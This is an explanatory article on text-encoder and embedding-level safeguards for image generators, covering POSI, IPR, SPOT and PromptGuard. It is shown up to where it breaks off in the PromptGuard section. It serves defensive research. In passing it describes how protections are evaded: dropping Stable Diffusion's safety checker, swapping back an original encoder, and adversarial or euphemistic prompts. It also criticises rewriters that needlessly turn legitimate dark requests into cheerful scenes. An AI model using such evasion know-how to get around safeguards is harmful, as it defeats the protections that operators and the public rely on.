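# Text-encoder and embedding-level safeguards for text-to-image generation

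## How a prompt steers an image generator, and where a safeguard can act

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. One network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numerical vectors, and a second network uses those vectors to generate the picture. Text-encoder and embedding-level safeguards keep the model from producing sexual, violent or otherwise unwanted pictures by checking or changing what reaches the second network. Some rewrite the prompt or add trained vectors to it. Others inspect or alter the encoder's output, or retrain the encoder.

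*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of the misuse that motivates this work. An online community with over 46,000 followers makes explicit pictures with Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022 whose weights anyone can download. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 3,000 instances of AI-generated child abuse imagery on dark web forums. Most of the research also uses Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), attributes this to the model's wide use. By one estimate, it had produced over 12 billion images, 80% of the AI images then online. Researchers still use the early 1.x versions as a base because their only built-in protection is a removable filter.

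### From words to a matrix

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) follows the prompt "a photo of dog" through the text encoder. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x has a vocabulary of 49,152 entries and comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The prompt's four words become four tokens. The tokenizer adds a start marker before them and an end-of-text token after them, then fills the remaining 71 of the encoder's 77 positions with padding.

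At this stage each token is an index number. The encoder looks up that number in a table that holds a vector of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. This vector is the token embedding. It does not depend on context, so "crane" has the same token embedding in a sentence about building sites as in a sentence about birds.

The next stage, a 12-layer transformer, adds context. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, so the vector for "crane" can reflect the words around it. The output is the prompt embedding, a matrix of 77 rows (one per position) and 768 columns, or 59,136 numbers in all.

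CLIP restricts this mixing with a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The row for "photo" is therefore the same in "a photo of dog" and "a photo of cat", because the animal comes later. The end-of-text token comes after all the words and can draw on every one of them, so CLIP's training uses its output as the summary of the whole text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, kept the mask so that the text encoder could start from an existing language model, an option it left for later work. This reason had nothing to do with image generation. Stable Diffusion passes on all 77 rows from the encoder, whereas CLIP uses only the summary.

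Padding turns out to carry meaning too. CLIP has no mask that hides the padding, so those positions also absorb information from the words before them. Yu and colleagues tested how much each part matters by masking chosen rows of the prompt embedding and comparing the resulting pictures:

- Masking any single row left the overall content intact, except for the start marker's row, without which generation failed to work properly.
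- Masking the rows of the words changed the picture heavily, while masking the same number of padding rows made almost no difference.
- Padding rows mattered less the further they stood from the words, and they seemed to hold style more than content.

They also found that replacing only the prompt embedding's row for "dog" with the row for "cat" swaps the animal and keeps the background, whereas retyping the prompt tends to change the whole scene. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, so the findings suggest tendencies rather than establish rates. Still, the findings explain why someone might want to edit a prompt embedding directly, and why deleting one offending row may fail, because traces of the word remain in the rows after it.

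Many newer image generators use the encoder from T5, a Google language model. This encoder has no causal mask, so every position in the text can draw on every other. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, calls this pattern "fully visible", and *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) treats "bidirectional" as a synonym. The T5 paper describes a causal mask as needlessly limiting when the model has the full text before it starts.

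This difference matters for safeguards because it determines which rows change when someone adds words or trained vectors to the end of a prompt. In CLIP, the rows for earlier words stay the same, and only the rows from the addition onward change, including the end-of-text row. In T5, every row can change. T5 also has no position that alone has access to the whole prompt, whereas in CLIP the end-of-text token is the only one of the prompt's words and markers with that access.

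Many later models have more than one text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second one to Stable Diffusion, and Flux.1, a more recent open model, combines CLIP with a large T5. A safeguard fitted to one encoder does not change the output of the other.

### From the matrix to a picture

The denoiser, the network that draws, works on a compressed form of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder for this purpose in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion. One half of the autoencoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and the other half turns the grid back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, so drawing takes far less computation.

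To train the denoiser, the developers take the latent of a captioned picture, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's prompt embedding. With *z* for the noisy latent, *t* for the step, *c* for the prompt embedding and ε for the noise, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(*z*, *t*, *c*)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of a few dozen steps, and ends with a clean latent that the autoencoder turns into a picture.

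The prompt embedding enters the denoiser through cross-attention. At several layers the denoiser computes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

The queries, *Q*, come from the image, with one vector for each location in the latent. The denoiser computes the keys, *K*, and the values, *V*, from the text by multiplying the prompt embedding by two learned matrices, *W*_K and *W*_V. The number *d* is the number of entries in each query. The denoiser compares each location's query with the 77 keys, the softmax turns the 77 scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion does this on square grids with sides of 64, 32, 16 and 8, so the finest grid has 4,096 locations, each with its own 77 weights. The weights for a word are often high where the object it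 names appears in the image, as they are for "cat" and "bird" in an example from *A-STAR* (2023).

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the prompt affects the image only through its embedding, so a single change to that embedding alters the keys and values in every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.

One more operation strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. Stable Diffusion does this with captions, and an empty caption stands for "no condition". At each step of generation the denoiser then makes two predictions, one with the prompt embedding *c* and one with the embedding of the empty caption, ∅, and combines them:

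ε̃ = ε_θ(*z*, ∅) + *s* · [ε_θ(*z*, *c*) − ε_θ(*z*, ∅)]

With *s* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. The usual setting is about 7.5, which multiplies the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise by that amount. The resulting pictures follow the prompt closely but vary less. Guidance amplifies the effect of any prompt, harmless or unsafe, and also the effect of a safeguard's corrections to the embedding.

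### Where a safeguard can act

A request passes through six points at which someone could intervene.

| Point | What exists there | What a safeguard can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The prompt as plain text | Block it, or replace it by means of a prompt rewriter (a language model that writes a safer version) |
| Token embeddings | One context-free vector per token | Add a soft prompt: trained vectors that correspond to no real word |
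| Encoder weights | The network that mixes the token embeddings | Retrain it so that unsafe prompts produce different outputs |
| Encoder output | The prompt embedding | Classify it, decode it back into text, or edit it |
| Denoiser | The latent and the noise predictions | Change the weights, or steer the predictions |
| Finished image | Pixels | Classify the picture and withhold it |

Text-side safeguards occupy the first four rows. Their usual rivals in experiments act on the denoiser.

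A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty caption in the guidance formula, so each step moves the picture toward the user's prompt and away from that description.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction, based on a fixed list of unwanted concepts such as violence and nudity. It pushes the picture away from those concepts wherever the user's prompt would pull toward them. SLD requires no training and comes in four strengths.

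Concept erasure changes a generator so it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the denoiser away from the concept, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) alters the matrices that bring text into the denoiser.

The literature sorts all these methods into two groups, but papers draw the line in different places. Qi and colleagues distinguish internal defences, which change how the generator computes, from external ones, which work as separate filters, and they count SLD as internal. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into model alignment and content moderation, and puts SLD under moderation with filters that block a prompt or an image. Classifying methods by where they act is more stable than using either pair of categories.

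The point where a safeguard acts also determines how much computation it can save and who can use it. Rewriting the prompt's wording works with any generator, including one that a company offers only as an online service, while safeguards at the middle four points require access to the model's internals. A check on the text can stop a request before the generator does the heavy computation of drawing the image. A check on the finished image can't save that computation, but it is the only check that examines what the user would receive.

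None of the six points is secure against a person who runs their own copy of the model. The download page for Stable Diffusion 1.4, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, has separate folders for the tokenizer, the text encoder, the denoiser, the autoencoder and the safety checker, an image classifier that withholds pictures it considers unsafe. The checker is easy to leave out, and some operators seem to have done so. Schramowski and colleagues sent the public image site lexica.art prompts that they knew would trigger the checker, and received the pictures. A retrained text encoder can similarly be replaced with the original. Text-side safeguards therefore make most sense for a service that runs the model on its own machines and gives users only a text box.

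A safeguard that detects a problem can refuse the request or produce a safe image instead. Stable Diffusion's safety checker refuses by replacing the picture with a black one. A substituting safeguard might draw a clothed figure where the prompt called for a nude one. Qi and colleagues argue for substitution because many unsafe pictures result from careless wording by people who meant no harm, and a black image is of little use to them. Refusal at least tells users that something was wrong, whereas they may mistake a silent substitute for the model's normal output. When a harmless prompt is wrongly flagged, a refusing system delivers nothing, while a substituting system still delivers a picture, though one that differs somewhat from the request.

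### Three possible sources of unsafe content

Which point is the best place to act depends on where unsafe content comes from, and there are three candidates.

The first is the wording. Many unsafe pictures come from prompts that ask for them plainly, but some do not, so finding and replacing the offending words is not enough.

The problem may also lie in the encoder's representation. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and it may give an innocent-looking prompt an embedding close to that of an explicit one. Reading the prompt would not reveal this, so a safeguard would have to examine or change the embedding.

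Unsafe content may also come from what the denoiser learned to draw. Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on more than 2.3 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a collection of web images whose creators labelled potentially inappropriate material but left it in. A denoiser trained on such images might add nudity or gore that neither the prompt nor its embedding called for. Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers filtered the training images because of this possibility.

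Stable Diffusion can produce nudity from prompts that don't ask for it. Schramowski and colleagues gave it prompts that combined a country term with the intentionally ambiguous word "body", such as "japanese body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and used NudeNet, an image classifier, to detect exposed genitalia. Over 75% of the images for Japan were explicit nudes, against an average of 35%. In an earlier search of the training data, they had found that 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's embedding space showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across the countries.

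They attribute this to the training data, which fits the third account, that the denoiser was trained on many such pictures with such captions. But the search used CLIP to judge which images were close to the phrase, so its result also suggests that the encoder links the phrase to those images. Safeguards in this field rest on different guesses about which link matters most.

### Test prompts and measures

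Evaluating a safeguard requires risky prompts to check whether it works and harmless ones to check what it spoils. The standard risky set is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published along with SLD. It holds 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for image generators, with scores from three detectors of inappropriate content. Some prompts openly describe such content, while others contain no explicit words but still tend to produce it. Yuan and colleagues list I2P as a set of malicious prompts in natural language, while Qi and colleagues treat it as an attack that uses euphemisms to get around safety measures.

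For harmless prompts, most papers use captions from COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The photographs can serve as a reference for what ordinary pictures look like.

A third kind of test uses adversarial prompts, which a safeguard accepts as harmless but which lead the generator to produce an unsafe picture. These prompts may read like ordinary sentences or like nonsense. Tests also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while in a black-box test, the attacker knows only its outputs.

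The most common measure of protection is the unsafe ratio, the share of generated images that an image classifier labels unsafe. This ratio depends on the classifier and on what counts as unsafe. Qi and colleagues use seven categories, from pornography to illegal activities, while Yuan and colleagues use four, including political content. Unsafe ratios from two papers are comparable only if both the prompts and the classifier match.

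The CLIP score is one of three measures of damage to harmless requests. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for the prompt, and many papers multiply it by 100. A higher score means that the picture fits the prompt better. The score has a clear meaning only for harmless prompts, because a safe picture generated from an unsafe prompt should fit that prompt less well.

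LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two individual pictures. It feeds both through a trained image network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. A score of 0 means no difference, and higher scores mean a more visible one. The protected model's picture can be compared with the unprotected model's picture for the same prompt and starting noise, or with a reference photograph.

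FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of pictures, for instance a model's outputs and the COCO photographs. An image network called Inception describes each picture as a vector. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the mean vectors of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariance matrices, the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that the sets of images resemble each other more. A model could reach a good FID with images that ignore their prompts, so papers report it alongside the CLIP score. All the measures described so far rely on trained networks, whose errors affect the results.

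Safeguards that detect unsafe prompts need different metrics. A detector scores each prompt, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system treats a prompt as unsafe. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

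However, a service has to choose one threshold. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of harmless prompts that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe and this rate is 10%. The detector then flags 95 unsafe prompts and 990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the prompts it flags are harmless.

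## POSI: a language model trained to rewrite unsafe prompts

POSI is a language model that rewrites risky prompts into safer ones. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first prompt rewriter built for safety.

POSI's design comes from Promptist, which rewrites prompts to make pictures more attractive (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022, *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*). Promptist first learns by imitation from pairs of plain and polished prompts. It then improves by trial and error, guided by scores for the pictures its prompts produce. Wu and colleagues kept both stages but trained their model to make pictures safer instead of more attractive.

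### Learning from GPT-3.5's rewrites

All of POSI's training prompts come from I2P. Wu and colleagues set aside 300 for testing, 50 from each of six categories: sexual content, harassment, self-harm, illegal activity, shocking content and violence. They divided the rest into 3,561 prompts for the imitation stage and 842 for the second stage.

No public collection paired unsafe prompts with safe counterparts, so the POSI team had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, write the counterparts. The team instructed the model to change only the harmful words and gave it a few examples, one of which changed "veins on an arm forming a rose" to "branches on an arm forming a rose". GPT-3.5 refused some of the prompts, which left 3,390 pairs.

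The rewriter itself is LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in its version with 7 billion parameters. With *x* for the original prompt and *x*′ for GPT-3.5's version, the first stage minimises the average of

−log *p*(*x*′ | *x*)

where *p* is the probability that LLaMA gives to GPT-3.5's version. This teaches LLaMA to make similar edits.

A service could instead put GPT-3.5 directly in front of its generator. Wu and colleagues argue against this because GPT-3.5 rewrites prompts without any information about the resulting pictures, which are still often unsafe, and because fine-tuning such a large model on picture scores would take too long. Their test of the imitation stage alone gives some indirect support to the first point. When trained on just the pairs, LLaMA lowered the unsafe ratio of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 300 test prompts only from 0.49 to 0.38.

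### The reward

The second stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. LLaMA rewrites a prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates ten images from the result, and a formula computes a reward from the images. PPO then adjusts LLaMA in small steps to make high-reward rewrites more likely. The method uses only the finished images, so the generator can remain a black box even during training.

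The reward for turning prompt *x* into prompt *x*′ is

*R* = (5 − 5*q*) + min(0.31, CLIP(*x*′, *i*)) − β · log[π(*x*′ | *x*) / π₀(*x*′ | *x*)]

*i* is a picture generated from *x*′, and *q* is the confidence of the image classifier Q16 that the picture is inappropriate. CLIP(*x*′, *i*) is the CLIP similarity between the rewritten prompt and the picture. The first two terms are averages over the ten pictures. In the last term, π is the rewriter being trained, π₀ is the version from the imitation stage, and β sets the term's weight.

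The safety term dominates this sum. If Q16's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the first term rises from 0.5 to 4, a gain of 3.5. The alignment term can add at most 0.31, the same gain as a 0.062 drop in Q16's confidence. Stable Diffusion's average CLIP similarity on I2P is already about 0.3, so an ordinary picture gets nearly the full 0.31. Wu and colleagues chose the cap because pursuing very high alignment made the rewriter less safe and the training unstable.

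The last term is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It grows when the rewriter gives a high probability to a prompt that the imitation-stage model would have given a low one. It is meant to stop the rewriter from drifting into meaningless text that happens to score well.

The reward doesn't directly measure whether the rewrite preserves the user's meaning, because the alignment term compares the picture with the rewritten prompt rather than the original. If a user asks for a battlefield and the rewriter returns "a bowl of fruit", a good picture of a bowl of fruit would score close to the maximum on the first two terms. Only the KL penalty discourages such a rewrite, by keeping the rewriter close to a model trained on GPT-3.5's small edits, which would rarely replace a battlefield with fruit.

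Wu and colleagues say that comparing the picture with the rewritten prompt makes training more stable and helps to preserve the harmless part of the request, because early in training the rewrite stays close to the original while being safer. Comparing the picture with the user's prompt instead would penalise the rewriter for removing the content it is supposed to remove. But their explanation covers only the early steps, and nothing in the alignment term keeps the rewrite close to the original later.

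In Promptist, by contrast, Hao and colleagues always compare the picture with the user's original prompt, so that the score reflects what the user wanted. Their relevance term, min(20 · CLIP − 5.6, 0), subtracts nothing when the similarity is at least 0.28. A fall from 0.28 to 0.26 lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.02 in POSI's reward.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

The tests used ten pictures per prompt. A picture counted as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, and NudeNet was set to flag bare bellies and armpits as well as nudity. Besides the 300 I2P prompts, Wu and colleagues used 30 template prompts, which earlier researchers had made by inserting phrases into a fixed sentence. These template prompts very often produce unsafe pictures. Wu and colleagues also tested POSI together with safeguards that act on the denoiser. The table gives unsafe ratios for Stable Diffusion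 1.4.

| Safeguard | I2P, without POSI | I2P, with POSI | Template, without POSI | Template, with POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Negative prompt | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| ESD | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| SLD, weak | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SLD, medium | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SLD, strong | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| SLD, maximum | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

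On its own, POSI halved the unsafe ratio measured by Q16 on I2P and cut it by almost two thirds on the template prompts. Because Q16 had also supplied the training reward, the team repeated the count with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC), which played no part in training. The MHSC ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on I2P and from 0.74 to 0.26 on the template prompts. These proportional reductions are similar to those measured by Q16, so POSI did more than learn to lower Q16's unsafe ratio.

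On I2P, the two stricter settings of SLD did better than POSI alone. POSI is more useful when added to another safeguard. Combined with a negative prompt, it reached 0.13, lower than any of the denoiser methods alone.

ESD is an exception, because its overall unsafe ratio on I2P was 0.24 with or without POSI. Adding POSI did change the ratio within categories, raising it from 0.22 to 0.31 for harassment and lowering it from 0.24 to 0.18 for violence. On the template prompts, ESD alone gave almost no protection, and POSI provided nearly all of the protection when the two were combined. An operator who already uses ESD would therefore benefit from POSI only for some kinds of prompt.

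Imitation training alone lowered the I2P ratio from 0.49 to 0.38, and adding the PPO stage lowered it to 0.24.

The rewriter also worked on generators it was not trained with. On I2P, it reduced the unsafe ratio from 0.45 to 0.25 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and from 0.43 to 0.23 for version 2.1. Wu and colleagues also wrote 20 prompts that two commercial services, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, both refused. After the rewriter revised them, DALL-E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney accepted 19. This shows that the revised prompts passed the services' own filters, which is weaker evidence than a count of unsafe pictures, and the sample of 20 prompts is small.

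### What the rewrites lose

The team used BLIP, a model that links images and text, to measure how closely the pictures still matched the users' original prompts. Adding POSI to the methods that steer generation lowered the similarity score by 12% on average. Like a CLIP score for an unsafe prompt, this score is hard to interpret, because it falls whether a picture loses unsafe content or anything else the user requested.

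Some of POSI's published rewrites are careful. One prompt asked for a film star in the style of Petrov-Vodkin's *Bathing of a Red Horse*. It contained no explicit words, but it produced an image that Wu and colleagues had to blur. POSI kept the star and the painting and added "a serene moment", and the new image was safe. This suggests that a rewriter trained on image scores can learn about risks that aren't apparent from the prompt's text.

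Other rewrites discard the subject. A request for an armed robbery seen by a shop's cat became "individual engaging in a friendly interaction with the bodega cat". The rewrite of a prompt for a wine bottle beside a skull made of smoke dropped both the skull and the smoke. A request for a painting of a disturbing, creepy person became "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch". Such failures would be expected when the reward is calculated without the user's prompt, though these examples are too few to show how common they are.

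POSI was also trained without harmless prompts, so it had no examples of leaving a prompt unchanged. Wu and colleagues did not test it on harmless prompts either. When another team later gave it 3,000 COCO captions, it left only 25.9% of them unchanged. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety and faithfulness to the prompt conflict and need a delicate balance.

### Iterative Prompt Refinement: checking the picture

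POSI uses images only during training. Two later systems tried to fix its weaknesses by checking the image generated for each request. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that a rewriter working from text alone may write a prompt that reads as safe but still yields a harmful image, especially with a generator other than the one used in training. They add that it may also rewrite a prompt that already produced a safe image.

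In Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), the generator first makes an image from the user's original prompt. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then receives that prompt and the image. It either outputs "keep", which ends the process, or writes a new prompt for another image. The cycle runs for up to three rounds, and in each round the model receives only the original prompt and the latest image.

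For training, Jeon and colleagues used the same number of I2P prompts as POSI's imitation stage, 3,390, and drew a picture for each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, supplied the decision to keep or rewrite. They fine-tuned a version of the Qwen2.5 vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on these decisions and then applied reinforcement learning. The score of a picture *i* for the user's prompt *p*₀ is

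*R*(*p*₀, *i*) = 1 − *q* + β · CLIP(*p*₀, *i*)

The CLIP term here uses the user's own prompt, as in Promptist, so losing the subject lowers the score.

Training on whole chains of pictures would be slow, so Jeon and colleagues rewarded the improvement in each round, *R* for the new picture minus *R* for the previous one. Over a full chain, the intermediate scores cancel and the improvements add up to the final score minus the first, so the model can train on single rounds. It also gets a bonus of 0.3 for "keep", so it learns to stop unless the expected gain from a rewrite is larger. With a bonus of 0.5, the model kept too many unsafe pictures, and the unsafe ratio after three rounds was 0.29, against 0.13 with 0.3.

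The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same test prompts and classifiers that Wu and colleagues used.

| Method | I2P, Q16 and NudeNet | I2P, MHSC | Template, Q16 and NudeNet | Template, MHSC | BLIP similarity on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSI | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.230 |
| IPR, one round | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.233 |
| IPR, three rounds | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.212 |

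Three rounds of IPR nearly halve POSI's unsafe ratio on I2P when measured with the first pair of classifiers. The ratio falls only from 0.13 for POSI to 0.11 for three rounds of IPR when measured with MHSC, and a single round is slightly worse than POSI. IPR's safety advantage on ordinary user prompts is therefore much less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Each comparison also comes from a single training run.

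With the extra rounds, the pictures matched the users' requests less closely, as measured by BLIP similarity. A larger model helped. With 7 billion parameters, IPR reached a BLIP similarity of 0.239 and an unsafe ratio of 0.16 after three rounds. By then it had accepted a picture in 89% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model, which mostly kept rewriting until it reached the limit.

Jeon and colleagues name the extra computation as the main drawback. Each round generates another image and runs the vision-language model again. The generator may also produce an unsafe image before it produces a safe one.

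### SPOT: rewriting only where the risk requires it

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, start from the question of how much a safeguard has to change. A generator begins from random noise, so a prompt determines a probability distribution over pictures, with some chance of an unsafe one. Total variation is a distance between two such distributions: the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of pictures. Lee and colleagues write *u* for the average unsafety score of a prompt's pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that

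*u*(after) ≥ *u*(before) − TV

where TV is the total variation between the distributions before and after the safeguard acts. The proof is short. For any threshold, the probability that a picture scores above it can change by at most TV. The average score is the average of these probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it cannot change by more than TV either.

Suppose a prompt produces an unsafe picture 60% of the time and a service allows at most 5%. The safeguard must then shift at least 55 percentage points of probability to safe pictures. A second prompt that produces an unsafe picture 2% of the time already meets this limit, so any change to it reduces faithfulness unnecessarily. Selective rewriting avoids this loss by leaving such prompts unchanged.

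The theorem is deliberately elementary, as its authors say. It sets a minimum amount of change but doesn't specify what should replace the unsafe pictures. A safeguard could meet the minimum exactly and still draw a bowl of fruit in place of the battlefield, so SPOT needs a separate way to keep the new prompt close to the original.

The system uses two existing models and trains neither. First, a language model proposes up to 16 rewrites at a time and estimates, from the text alone, how unsafe each one is. SPOT picks the candidate *c*′ that minimises

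*J* = *d*(*c*, *c*′) + 20 · max(0, *û*(*c*′) − τ)

Here *d* is the angle between the sentence embeddings of the original prompt *c* and the candidate, *û* is the estimated unsafety, and τ is the tolerance, 0.05 by default. The original prompt is itself a candidate, so a prompt that already passes can stay unchanged. After up to three such steps, the generator makes an image from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model trained for safety scores it. If the image exceeds the tolerance, SPOT starts again.

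The weight of 20 heavily favours safety over closeness in meaning. The angle can never exceed π, about 3.14, while an estimated unsafety of 0.21 already adds a penalty of 3.2. Any candidate within the tolerance would be preferred to such a prompt, however remote its meaning. Keeping the original subject therefore depends largely on the language model proposing sensible candidates.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT reduced the unsafe ratio on I2P from 0.36 to 0.06. On CoProV2, a set of prompts in seven unsafe categories, the ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.04. Results on SDXL were similar. When Lee and colleagues disguised prompts with four published attack methods, the CoProV2 ratio rose to at most 0.06. The graders were again Q16 and NudeNet, but SPOT was not trained against either.

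SPOT left 97.7% of the 3,000 harmless COCO captions unchanged, compared with 54.9% for IPR, and the CLIP score on COCO fell only from 33.42 to 33.36. The language model reduces the computation needed for the search by discarding poor candidates before any picture is generated. SPOT needed 1.78 attempts per prompt on average and was 61% faster than IPR. It ran out of attempts on 3.6% of prompts and returned the last picture for each, even though the check had rejected it.

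The instructions behind these numbers are strict. Every rewritten prompt must describe a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if the original had a different atmosphere. The checking model must reject any picture it is not sure is safe for toddlers. In one example, a request for xenophobic graffiti on the wall of a multicultural neighbourhood became a mural celebrating diversity.

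SPOT's check evidently goes well beyond the usual definition of unsafe and rejects many pictures that the graders would accept, which helps to explain its low ratios. When the team generated pictures from 1,000 unsafe CoProV2 prompts without any safeguard, only 4.4% passed SPOT's check. In the main tests, Q16 and NudeNet passed about half of the unprotected pictures from the same collection. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so the 97.7% figure does not show what happens to a legitimate but gloomy request, such as a cover for a ghost story.

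Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a prompt's meaning may be impossible when the unsafe content is the point of the request. They also report no error bars, because rerunning all the competing methods would have required too many resources.

### The case for and against rewriting in words

The main advantage of plain text is that every generator accepts it, and a rewritten prompt reaches every text encoder in a model such as SDXL or Flux.1. POSI's results on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 confirm that a rewriter can work with different generators without retraining, and SPOT's results on SDXL support this.

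People can also read the rewritten prompts. An operator can inspect a log of them and find the one that turned a creepy portrait into a charcoal sketch of enlightenment. A service could show the new prompt to the user, which would remove the risk that someone mistakes a substitute picture for the model's normal output. None of the three systems requires showing the prompt, but doing so would be harder with a safeguard that edits vectors.

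The main drawback of rewriting is that it can change what a prompt means. The rewriter puts a safe version of the request into a new sentence, and its training or instructions determine how much of the original remains. POSI and SPOT both tend to produce cheerful prompts, POSI because cheerful pictures earn high rewards and SPOT because its instructions require it. This may be acceptable in a children's service, but it would make the tool unreliable for illustrators, journalists or historians, who regularly deal with war, grief and crime.

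Changing a prompt's wording also controls the picture only indirectly. Stable Diffusion produced nudity from phrases such as "japanese body", which contain nothing to delete, so a rewriter has to know which words to add. POSI can learn such words from picture scores, but it learns what works on Stable Diffusion 1.4. IPR and SPOT are less exposed to this problem because they check the actual picture, but they must generate it before they can decide, which loses part of the efficiency that makes text-side checks attractive.

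The evidence favours rewriting prompts selectively and checking the generated image over POSI's practice of rewriting nearly every prompt, at least where the operator has enough computing capacity. There is much weaker evidence on whether any of these systems preserves what users of risky but legitimate prompts wanted, because the published measures of meaning are automatic similarity scores. All three systems are also limited to sentences that a language model can write, whereas PromptGuard adds trained vectors that correspond to no word.

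## PromptGuard: a universal soft prompt appended to every request

PromptGuard adds four trained vectors to the end of every prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. Yuan and colleagues took the idea from the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places before each conversation. An image generator has no separate channel for such instructions and treats any added sentence as part of the scene to draw. PromptGuard therefore uses a soft prompt, whose vectors training can adjust freely instead of choosing among the words in CLIP's vocabulary.

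PromptGuard appends the same four vectors to every prompt, safe or unsafe, so it doesn't need a classifier to identify risky prompts or a language model to rewrite them. But it is hard to find vectors that change unsafe images a lot and harmless ones very little.

### Four new vocabulary entries

To create a vector, the team adds a placeholder to the tokenizer's vocabulary and a matching row of 768 numbers to the table of token embeddings. Training changes only that row and leaves the other token embeddings, the encoder's 12 layers, the autoencoder and the denoiser fixed. Textual inversion, an older technique, uses the same approach to teach a generator a new object or style from a few pictures.

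PromptGuard trains a separate vector for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content) because the categories look so different that a single vector might have to learn conflicting things. After training, it joins the four vectors into one soft prompt of 3,072 numbers.

Training requires pairs of pictures that differ only in their unsafe parts. The team collected 789 unsafe prompts, nearly half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures from them. They then made a safe version of each picture with SDEdit, which adds noise to an existing picture and removes it again under a different prompt. This tends to preserve the layout while changing the details. For sexual pictures, the new prompt was "Fully dressed person, safe for work." For the other categories, GPT-4o wrote a safe version of the original prompt. The team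 checked the pairs by hand and discarded originals that were already safe.

The training data also include 200 harmless prompts with their pictures. They cover animals, food, people, landscapes, transport and home scenes.

### The losses

For a harmless prompt, the soft vector should leave the denoiser's work undisturbed. Training adds noise to the harmless picture, appends the vector to its prompt and asks the denoiser to predict the noise. The loss is

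*L*_b = ‖ε − ε_θ(*z*, *t*, *c*_b)‖²

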